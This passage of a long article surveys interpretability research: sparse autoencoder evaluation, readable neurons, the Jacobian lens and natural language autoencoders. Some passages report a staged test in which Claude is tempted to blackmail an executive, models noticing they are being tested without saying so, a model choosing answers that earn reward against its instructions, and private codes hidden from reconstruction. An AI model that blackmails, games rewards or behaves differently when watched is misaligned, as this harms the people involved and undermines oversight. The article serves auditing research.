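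Leo Gao, who had led the work on GPT-4, basically agreed, and added that a common score is misleadingly high because it compares the damage from using the autoencoder with the damage from blanking the activation entirely. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the autoencoder and 10.0 with the activation blanked. By this score, the autoencoder recovers 95 percent of the loss, although an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 could undo a great deal of training. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting losses into computing power is difficult in practice, and that researchers did not know how to judge an autoencoder's quality. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

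### A test with known features

Since nobody has a list of a real model's features, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, which means an angle of less than about 37 degrees.

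In the easier version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK found 3. TopK found 99.9 percent of them, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on active features made training less likely to settle on a different decomposition.

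In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent.

Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which explains how a dictionary can miss so many and still reconstruct well. With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all appearances. The behaviour an auditor worries about may be rare, so a high score for variance explained is no assurance that the dictionary has a feature for it.

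The artificial features appeared independently of each other, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic version would only be harder. That isn't certain, because a trained network may arrange its features so that they interfere less than random directions do. Still, the method failed even though its assumptions held exactly, so we shouldn't assume it works in real networks, where they hold only roughly.

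### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on activations from real language models. Here they could not count recovered features, so they asked whether the usual tests could tell a trained dictionary from one that training had barely been allowed to change. They built three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and only its encoder learns.
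- The frozen encoder has random patterns that determine what activates each feature. It learns only the thresholds and the directions.
- The softly frozen decoder can move its directions during training, but each must stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point.

The softly frozen version came close to the fully trained one on every test:

| Test | Fully trained | Softly frozen |
|---|---|---|
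| Fraction of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the interpretability test, one language model labels a feature and another uses the label to predict which texts activate it. The probing test measures how well a concept such as sentiment can be detected from the single best feature for it. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests. In the editing test, researchers transfer some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

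However, training can tilt every entry in the softly frozen dictionary a long way towards a useful direction. An entry that stays within 37 degrees of its starting direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline therefore shows that good scores don't require exact directions, but not that a dictionary can get them without learning.

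The stricter baselines did worse on some tests. With 160 active features, the frozen decoder explained 58 percent of the variance and the frozen encoder 60 percent, while the trained dictionary explained 85 percent. On editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. These gaps suggest that trained dictionaries learn something about the activations. On probing, though, the frozen decoder scored 0.70 with 225 active features, the same as the trained dictionary, and the frozen encoder 0.65. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often correlate with a concept by chance.

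The interpretability test measures when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Both decoder baselines have an encoder that learns freely, so their high scores are less surprising. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. Still, some of those features seemed to represent quite abstract concepts, even though the patterns that activated them were not trained.

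A more extreme control uses a language model that has not been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-imaging software appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. An untrained network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the input, so a feature can be active mostly on legal text because of patterns in the text itself. Researchers who report an interesting feature should check whether the same procedure finds similar features in an untrained copy of the model.

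Korznikov and colleagues seem right to describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the autoencoders. Clearly beating all three handicapped versions would be much stronger evidence for a new design than today's scores are.

### A different seed gives different features

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, and the random seed that sets them can affect which features it learns. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) among several papers that found autoencoders sensitive to their starting weights and settings.

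This can happen in the two-neuron layer if its activations point in every direction equally often. Rotating all three feature directions by the same angle, say 20 degrees, would then give the same reconstruction with the same average penalty, so the seed would decide the angle. Real activations are less uniform, but many sparse decompositions have no unique solution unless the data meet strict conditions.

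Dictionaries trained with different seeds can differ without either being wrong. If a language model has millions of features and each dictionary has room for only 73,728, each could contain a different sample of real ones. But lack of room cannot explain the failures in the artificial test, where every dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were features. A researcher who has trained one dictionary can reasonably say that a direction is active on legal text and affects the output. To call it one of the model's own units, they should at least find it again with other seeds.

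### Usefulness against simple baselines

Dictionaries did poorly in early comparisons with simpler methods. Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. One common baseline is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Korznikov and colleagues also cite disappointing results from Smith and colleagues on practical tasks, and two papers in which autoencoder features generalised poorly.

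Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve practical safety problems directly and to measure its progress with experiments.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders say the steering comparison was unfair, and *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* later answered AxBench. They also say the critics expected too much. Some researchers had hoped that dictionaries would eventually list everything a model represents, so that developers could check the list for dangerous concepts. The synthetic test is a serious problem for that plan, because a list missing most of the rare concepts can't show that a model lacks a dangerous one. The test matters less to people who want a rough way to generate hypotheses that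 they will test by other means.

The best argument for training a dictionary of features is that the baselines need labels. If a developer already has examples of harmful requests, a probe or a difference in means is simpler, and there is little reason to train a dictionary of 73,728 features to find one of them. A dictionary is worth training when nobody knows what to look for, and benchmarks that give every method a named concept don't test that use.

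Researchers still use dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists sparse autoencoders for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Another way to find features without labels is to build each one from a small group of neurons that tend to be active together, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups (2026)* does. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than both sparse autoencoders and the difference in means. Features with related meanings shared combinations of neurons.

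### Were the neurons readable all along?

All of this assumes that the neurons themselves are too tangled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on them too early. He helped produce the original evidence for tangled neurons and now thinks that he and others misread it.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this on weak tools and an architecture that learned badly in its deep layers. With later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions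 stood for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts.

Another piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car feature from those dog neurons, and Cammarata says none do.

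For most of the mixed neurons that remain, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

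Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

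He calls the new audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so counting weak activations makes it appear to represent more concepts. The results also depend heavily on what an auditor accepts as "related", and an auditor who hopes to find clean neurons can usually think of a link between two things.

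The essay divided researchers. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works, and thought the essay gave outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

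### Evidence since the essay

Potts's criticism was reasonable in October, when the language-model figures came from preliminary audits. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported experiments on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also grouped each neuron's strong activations by what the neuron was doing in the computation, and most neurons had one group that mattered far more than any other.

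Tigges and colleagues' written descriptions of neurons passed some demanding tests. Given only a description, a language model could imitate the neuron well enough to undo 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it. The model could also write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions separated texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy, but this test was easier because most random texts have nothing to do with the neuron's concept. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

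A reply on the forum LessWrong tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
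|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, their model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent cleanness came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

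These counts help explain why Cammarata and Hilton disagree so much about the same networks. Cammarata estimates how many parts have a recognisable job, while Hilton is talking about how much of the whole network anyone understands. If 97 percent of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model had a clear job, more than 8,000 of those needed for a typical token would still not have one. A reader who knew all 286,000 jobs would still have to work out how they combine to produce the next word. Readable neurons would be a better starting point than tangled ones, but they fall far short of explaining what the model does.

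*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability (2026)*, another LessWrong reply, raises the separate worry that a description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may leave out what the neuron does on unusual inputs. Those inputs matter most because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has seen yet.

### What would be left of superposition

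Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition would still exist. The neurons he describes are in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Autoencoders such as those of Korznikov and colleagues decompose the residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads and adds to. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to that stream, scaled by its activation. The largest Gemma 3 model has more than a million such neurons but a residual stream of only a few thousand numbers, so the neurons' directions have to overlap.

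The neurons serve as a dictionary that comes with the model, so researchers don't have to train it and it doesn't change with an autoencoder's seed. It may also be about as sparse as a trained dictionary, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Transcoders are a related kind of trained dictionary that imitates an MLP block, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many of their features are "neurons in disguise".

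Looking at what a neuron adds can explain why it activates for seemingly unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a password-cracking tool and for one of the four Gospels. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, though it would look polysemantic from its activations alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a list of single neurons would not show where the model stores the fact. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons for a similar reason, and cites earlier work in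 which models did arithmetic with small sets of neurons that each applied a simple rule.

Developers who train their own models can also make the neurons more readable from the start. *Sparse Transformer (2026)* allows only a few neurons to be active at a time during training. In an interpretability test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a model of the same width without the limit. Some neurons were quite specific, such as one for the moral at the end of a story.

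For everyday safety work, the choice again depends on whether labels exist. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. A developer without labels can therefore try the model's own neurons before training a dictionary.

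## Putting activations into words

A dictionary of features, like a list of neurons, gives researchers thousands of numbered parts whose meanings still have to be worked out. Language models now do much of this work. They can label features one at a time, and researchers can use their vocabulary to decode a layer. Researchers have also trained some models to write paragraphs about a single activation. Methods that allow freer wording can express more, but they can also produce more false claims.

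### Labels for features

To label a feature, researchers ask a language model what the texts that most activate it have in common. A second model then predicts the feature's behaviour from the label alone, as in the interpretability test for sparse autoencoders. To find out how stable the resulting scores are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four of them:

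- Simulation asks the second model to predict the feature's activation on every token, and correlates the predictions with the real values.
- Detection asks it to separate texts that activate the feature from random ones.
- Fuzzing marks some tokens in a text and asks whether they are the ones that activate the feature.
- Purity asks it to rate how well each text fits the label, then checks whether the texts that fit best also have the strongest activations.

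Researchers use such scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but van der Ben and colleagues found that incidental choices affected all four scores more than the design did in the two language models they studied, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. These choices, whose effects were combined, were the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the design for less than 7 percent.

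A stable average score can hide changes in which features score best. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for every score except fuzzing, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce, or less. A researcher who publishes the ten clearest features in a dictionary may therefore be publishing features that scored well by luck.

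Some variation in scores between text collections is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain why the top ten by simulation score also did not match between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. Detection scores were the most stable overall, while fuzzing scores changed even when the researchers only reworded the label.

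A stable score would still not prove that a label is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this kind of test cannot distinguish a label that captures what a feature represents from one that captures something correlated with it. If all the lender's applicants have as many children as missed payments, the label "number of children" predicts the missed-payments feature perfectly, but it fails once the lender gets applicants for whom the two numbers differ.

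### Reading a layer with the model's own vocabulary

A language model's last step, the unembedding, turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training and works well in late layers, but it can produce gibberish in earlier ones because the model may store the same information along different directions there.

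Suppose a model's unembedding takes the score for "legs" from the first number in the activation and the score for "spider" from the second. At an early layer, the model stores "spider" in the first number, and later layers swap the two numbers. If the early activation is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "legs" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0, even though the activation represents "spider".

The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers do on average. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they proceed as follows:

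1. Run the model on a thousand ordinary texts. For each position $t$ and each position $t'$ at or after it, calculate how a small change in the activation at $t$ would change the final activation at $t'$.
2. Average the results into a single matrix, $J_\ell$.
3. To read an activation $h_\ell$, multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the unembedding $W_U$ and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols,

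$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ swaps the numbers, so (2, 0) becomes (0, 2) and the top word is "spider". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

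*J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to an open model, Gemma-3-4B, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

Averaging keeps the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, and drops those it promotes in only one text. But it also cancels out opposing effects. If a direction makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. The basic lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

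### Swapping and removing the words

A readable list of words could still be a by-product that the model never uses, so Anthropic's researchers changed the activations to test this. Given a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers "8". When the researchers swapped the activation's amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer became "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the "spider" direction simply contains some "8".

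The lens would look like a very poor approximation if judged only by the variance it explains. About 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10 percent of the activation's variance, yet most of its effect on reasoning seems to come from them. For another 90 questions, the researchers estimated the direction of the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part that lens directions can express and a remainder. Swapping the expressible part, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, redirected the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent of cases, and in only 6 percent when the researchers kept the swap from changing the lens directions.

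A representation's role can depend on the task. After a model read a Spanish passage, replacing its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

A broader ablation deleted the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably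 because it no longer had to hold them in its activations.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things the model can do without these directions. This slightly oversimplifies the results. The model could still choose a fact from four options, but it often failed to produce one itself, and free-form trivia was among the tasks on which it did much worse.

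The lens appeals to auditors because it can reveal concepts that the model never writes. In a staged test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model does not normally attempt blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did after the researchers removed the directions for such concepts, which is good evidence that those directions affected its behaviour. However, an auditor couldn't have learned from the word "fake" alone what was fake or whether it mattered.

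Outside work supports the lens in part. In the commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method finds something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into results interpreted after the fact. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mathematically traces the readout to predictions about the near future and a small number of concepts, which suggests that the readout is less suited to distant plans.

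A simpler tool is sometimes enough. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 errors by the language model Minerva-7B. Within a chosen band of layers, the Jacobian lens detected signs of the correct answer in 25 of them and a linear probe in 14. At its best layer, the probe detected them in 18, and the difference from the lens was no longer statistically significant. The Jacobian lens also read activations better than the logit lens did, but was not clearly better for changing the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers themselves found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably. The logit lens takes almost no computation, so it makes sense to try it first.

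### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. In principle, it can therefore express relations that a list of words cannot, such as that Alice lent Bob a book and not the other way round. Karvonen and colleagues, who named the method, showed that it works better if the oracle is first trained to reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation.

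The training questions need known answers. In one dataset, a prompt tells an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, and researchers record an activation from the conversation that follows. They then train the oracle to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour from that activation alone. After training, the oracle can answer questions that were not in the dataset, but nobody can be sure how far beyond its training examples it is reliable.

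Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles on this dataset and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked to explain a response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The researchers used a minimal recipe with one narrow dataset, so better oracles may make things up less often.

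A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents a user as Russian can guess "yes" because the question mentions Russian. The word is stronger evidence when it appears in an unprompted description. A developer who already has a precise question and labelled examples can also train a probe, which takes less compute and can't make up an explanation.

### Natural language autoencoders

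Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. It needs no question as input and consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, which takes the place of one token's usual input, and the verbalizer replies with a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original, using a learned matrix and constant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise

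$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, $AV$ the verbalizer, $z$ a description it writes and $AR$ the reconstructor. Training has two stages.

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many pieces of text and lists what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
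2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer to the original. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. This raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty for departing from its style keep the text in English. They also build in assumptions, since Opus wrote the warm-start summaries without seeing any activations.

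The method takes a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The descriptions contain real information. Another model can usually answer questions about a text from their summary of its language, topic or likely continuation. But a language model that read the text would probably score well too, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The descriptions are worth producing only when they reveal something about the model that the text does not, as when they led researchers to the faulty translations behind Claude's Russian replies.

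In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions follow the activation systematically. They added and subtracted the activations for words in analogies such as king − man + woman, then passed the result to a verbalizer. In four open models, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named the target word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted one. The target still appeared in 77 to 82 percent of descriptions for analogies in which the verbalizer never named it when given only the third word's activation. The verbalizers had no training on sums of activations, so this is good evidence that their text depends on directions in the activation.

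### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, an edit to the description should correspond to a predictable change in the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Claude normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

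They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted the original result from the edited one. Calling the difference $\Delta$, they changed the activation at the line break to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

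This shows that the reconstructor can turn text into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a direction for "mouse" might put mice in any poem. A second experiment avoided that weakness. Claude had to give an odd number but could see from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random direction did, although the edited description mentioned no particular number. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not replicate through Claude's public interface.

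### How often the text is false

Descriptions often include specific claims that are false. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gets the subject right but offers three wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis and "Tracy Ellzell".

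Lek and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions of activations into claims and check each claim against the text that preceded the activation. In the four released autoencoders they tested, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. These figures overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because a correct statement about what the model was going to write next may have no support in the earlier text. Even so, the figures are far too high for anyone to rely on a single claim.

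Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often correct than those that appeared once. They advise reading for themes and repetition. Both rules come from claims that can be checked against a text, and nobody knows whether they hold for claims about what the model intends or believes.

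It is also unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, so each result may be correct for its own setup. Neither team found the decline in such claims that one would expect if better reconstruction required more accurate claims.

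### Why good reconstruction permits false claims

Suppose a verbalizer describes the activation (4, 2, 2) in the loan network, which stands for three missed payments, one child and two months of savings. It states all three facts correctly but falsely adds that the applicant lives in Lisbon. The activation contains nothing about cities, so the reconstructor can ignore Lisbon and rebuild the activation exactly, and the false claim adds no reconstruction error.

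Dingeto tested for this on a released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This scale measures the angle between activations, so the score is not a fraction of variance explained. Yet only about 2 percent of the replacements made a detectable difference.

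That figure is a lower bound because the test misses a lot: in a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7 or 8 percent, which is still small. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject. A probe was also only about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the subject. Much of the missing detail was probably never in the activation, and the verbalizer generated plausible but invented details instead.

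False text can also give a good reconstruction if the reconstructor learns to undo the verbalizer's errors. Suppose the verbalizer always swaps "missed payments" and "children", and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The description "one missed payment, three children, two months of savings" then rebuilds (4, 2, 2) exactly, although two of its three claims are false.

Dingeto found private codes like this in small models trained on template-generated stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes developed in all five runs with standard training. One code used a detail that the model had not read yet, so the words could not have described the activation. To expose the codes, he gave the same text to an independently trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent,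 while true claims kept their influence.

Nobody has shown that the autoencoders for Claude contain such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by shuffling descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This result is reassuring about codes that depend on exact wording, but less so about the exchange in the loan example, because "three children" would still be false in French and the reconstructor could decode it just as well. An independent reconstructor would be a better test.

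### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld generalize from these failures, arguing that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to rebuild an activation, but not that it explains the activation correctly. The reconstructor only needs text that distinguishes the activation from others, and such text can be wrong about what the activation represents or does. Similarly, a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its plot.

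They contrast this with an experiment that tested the hypothesis that Claude first represents Texas when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The model's answer could have refuted the hypothesis, whereas in a natural language autoencoder, the reconstructor used to evaluate a description was trained together with the verbalizer that produced it.

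The argument seems right about the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues cite Zhang and Turner, who found that autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed about equally well, even though some gave more plausible descriptions than others. The descriptions may still be useful, because the warm start means words begin with their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also confirmed their case studies by other means, such as training data and attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect one another and the output.

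Descriptions of activations are harder to verify when no independent check settles their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched descriptions for signs that Claude represented a situation as a test without saying so. They found such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations Claude never mentioned being tested. This measure fell when they made prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the concept of being tested.

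Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they note that a representation of "artificial prompt" or "benchmark format" would respond in the same way, so the results do not establish that the model believes it is being tested. This may not matter much to a developer comparing two versions of an evaluation, but it matters a great deal if a regulator treats the text as proof that the model held this belief, or the absence of such text as proof that it did not.

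### Repairs

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims, but this is difficult. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction, it learned to merge and repackage sentences so that more of them counted, and an independent audit found no improvement. He then changed the target model instead, training small classifiers alongside it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the template models, new verbalizers stated those facts almost perfectly and developed no codes. On the pretrained model Pythia-160M, they got 44 to 46 percent right, compared with almost none without the change. But a developer has to choose the facts in advance, which gives up much of the method's advantage over a probe.

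In September 2026 Lek and colleagues proposed changing the reward because the standard one ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The text "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). The best single guess is no better than before, so the text gets no reward.

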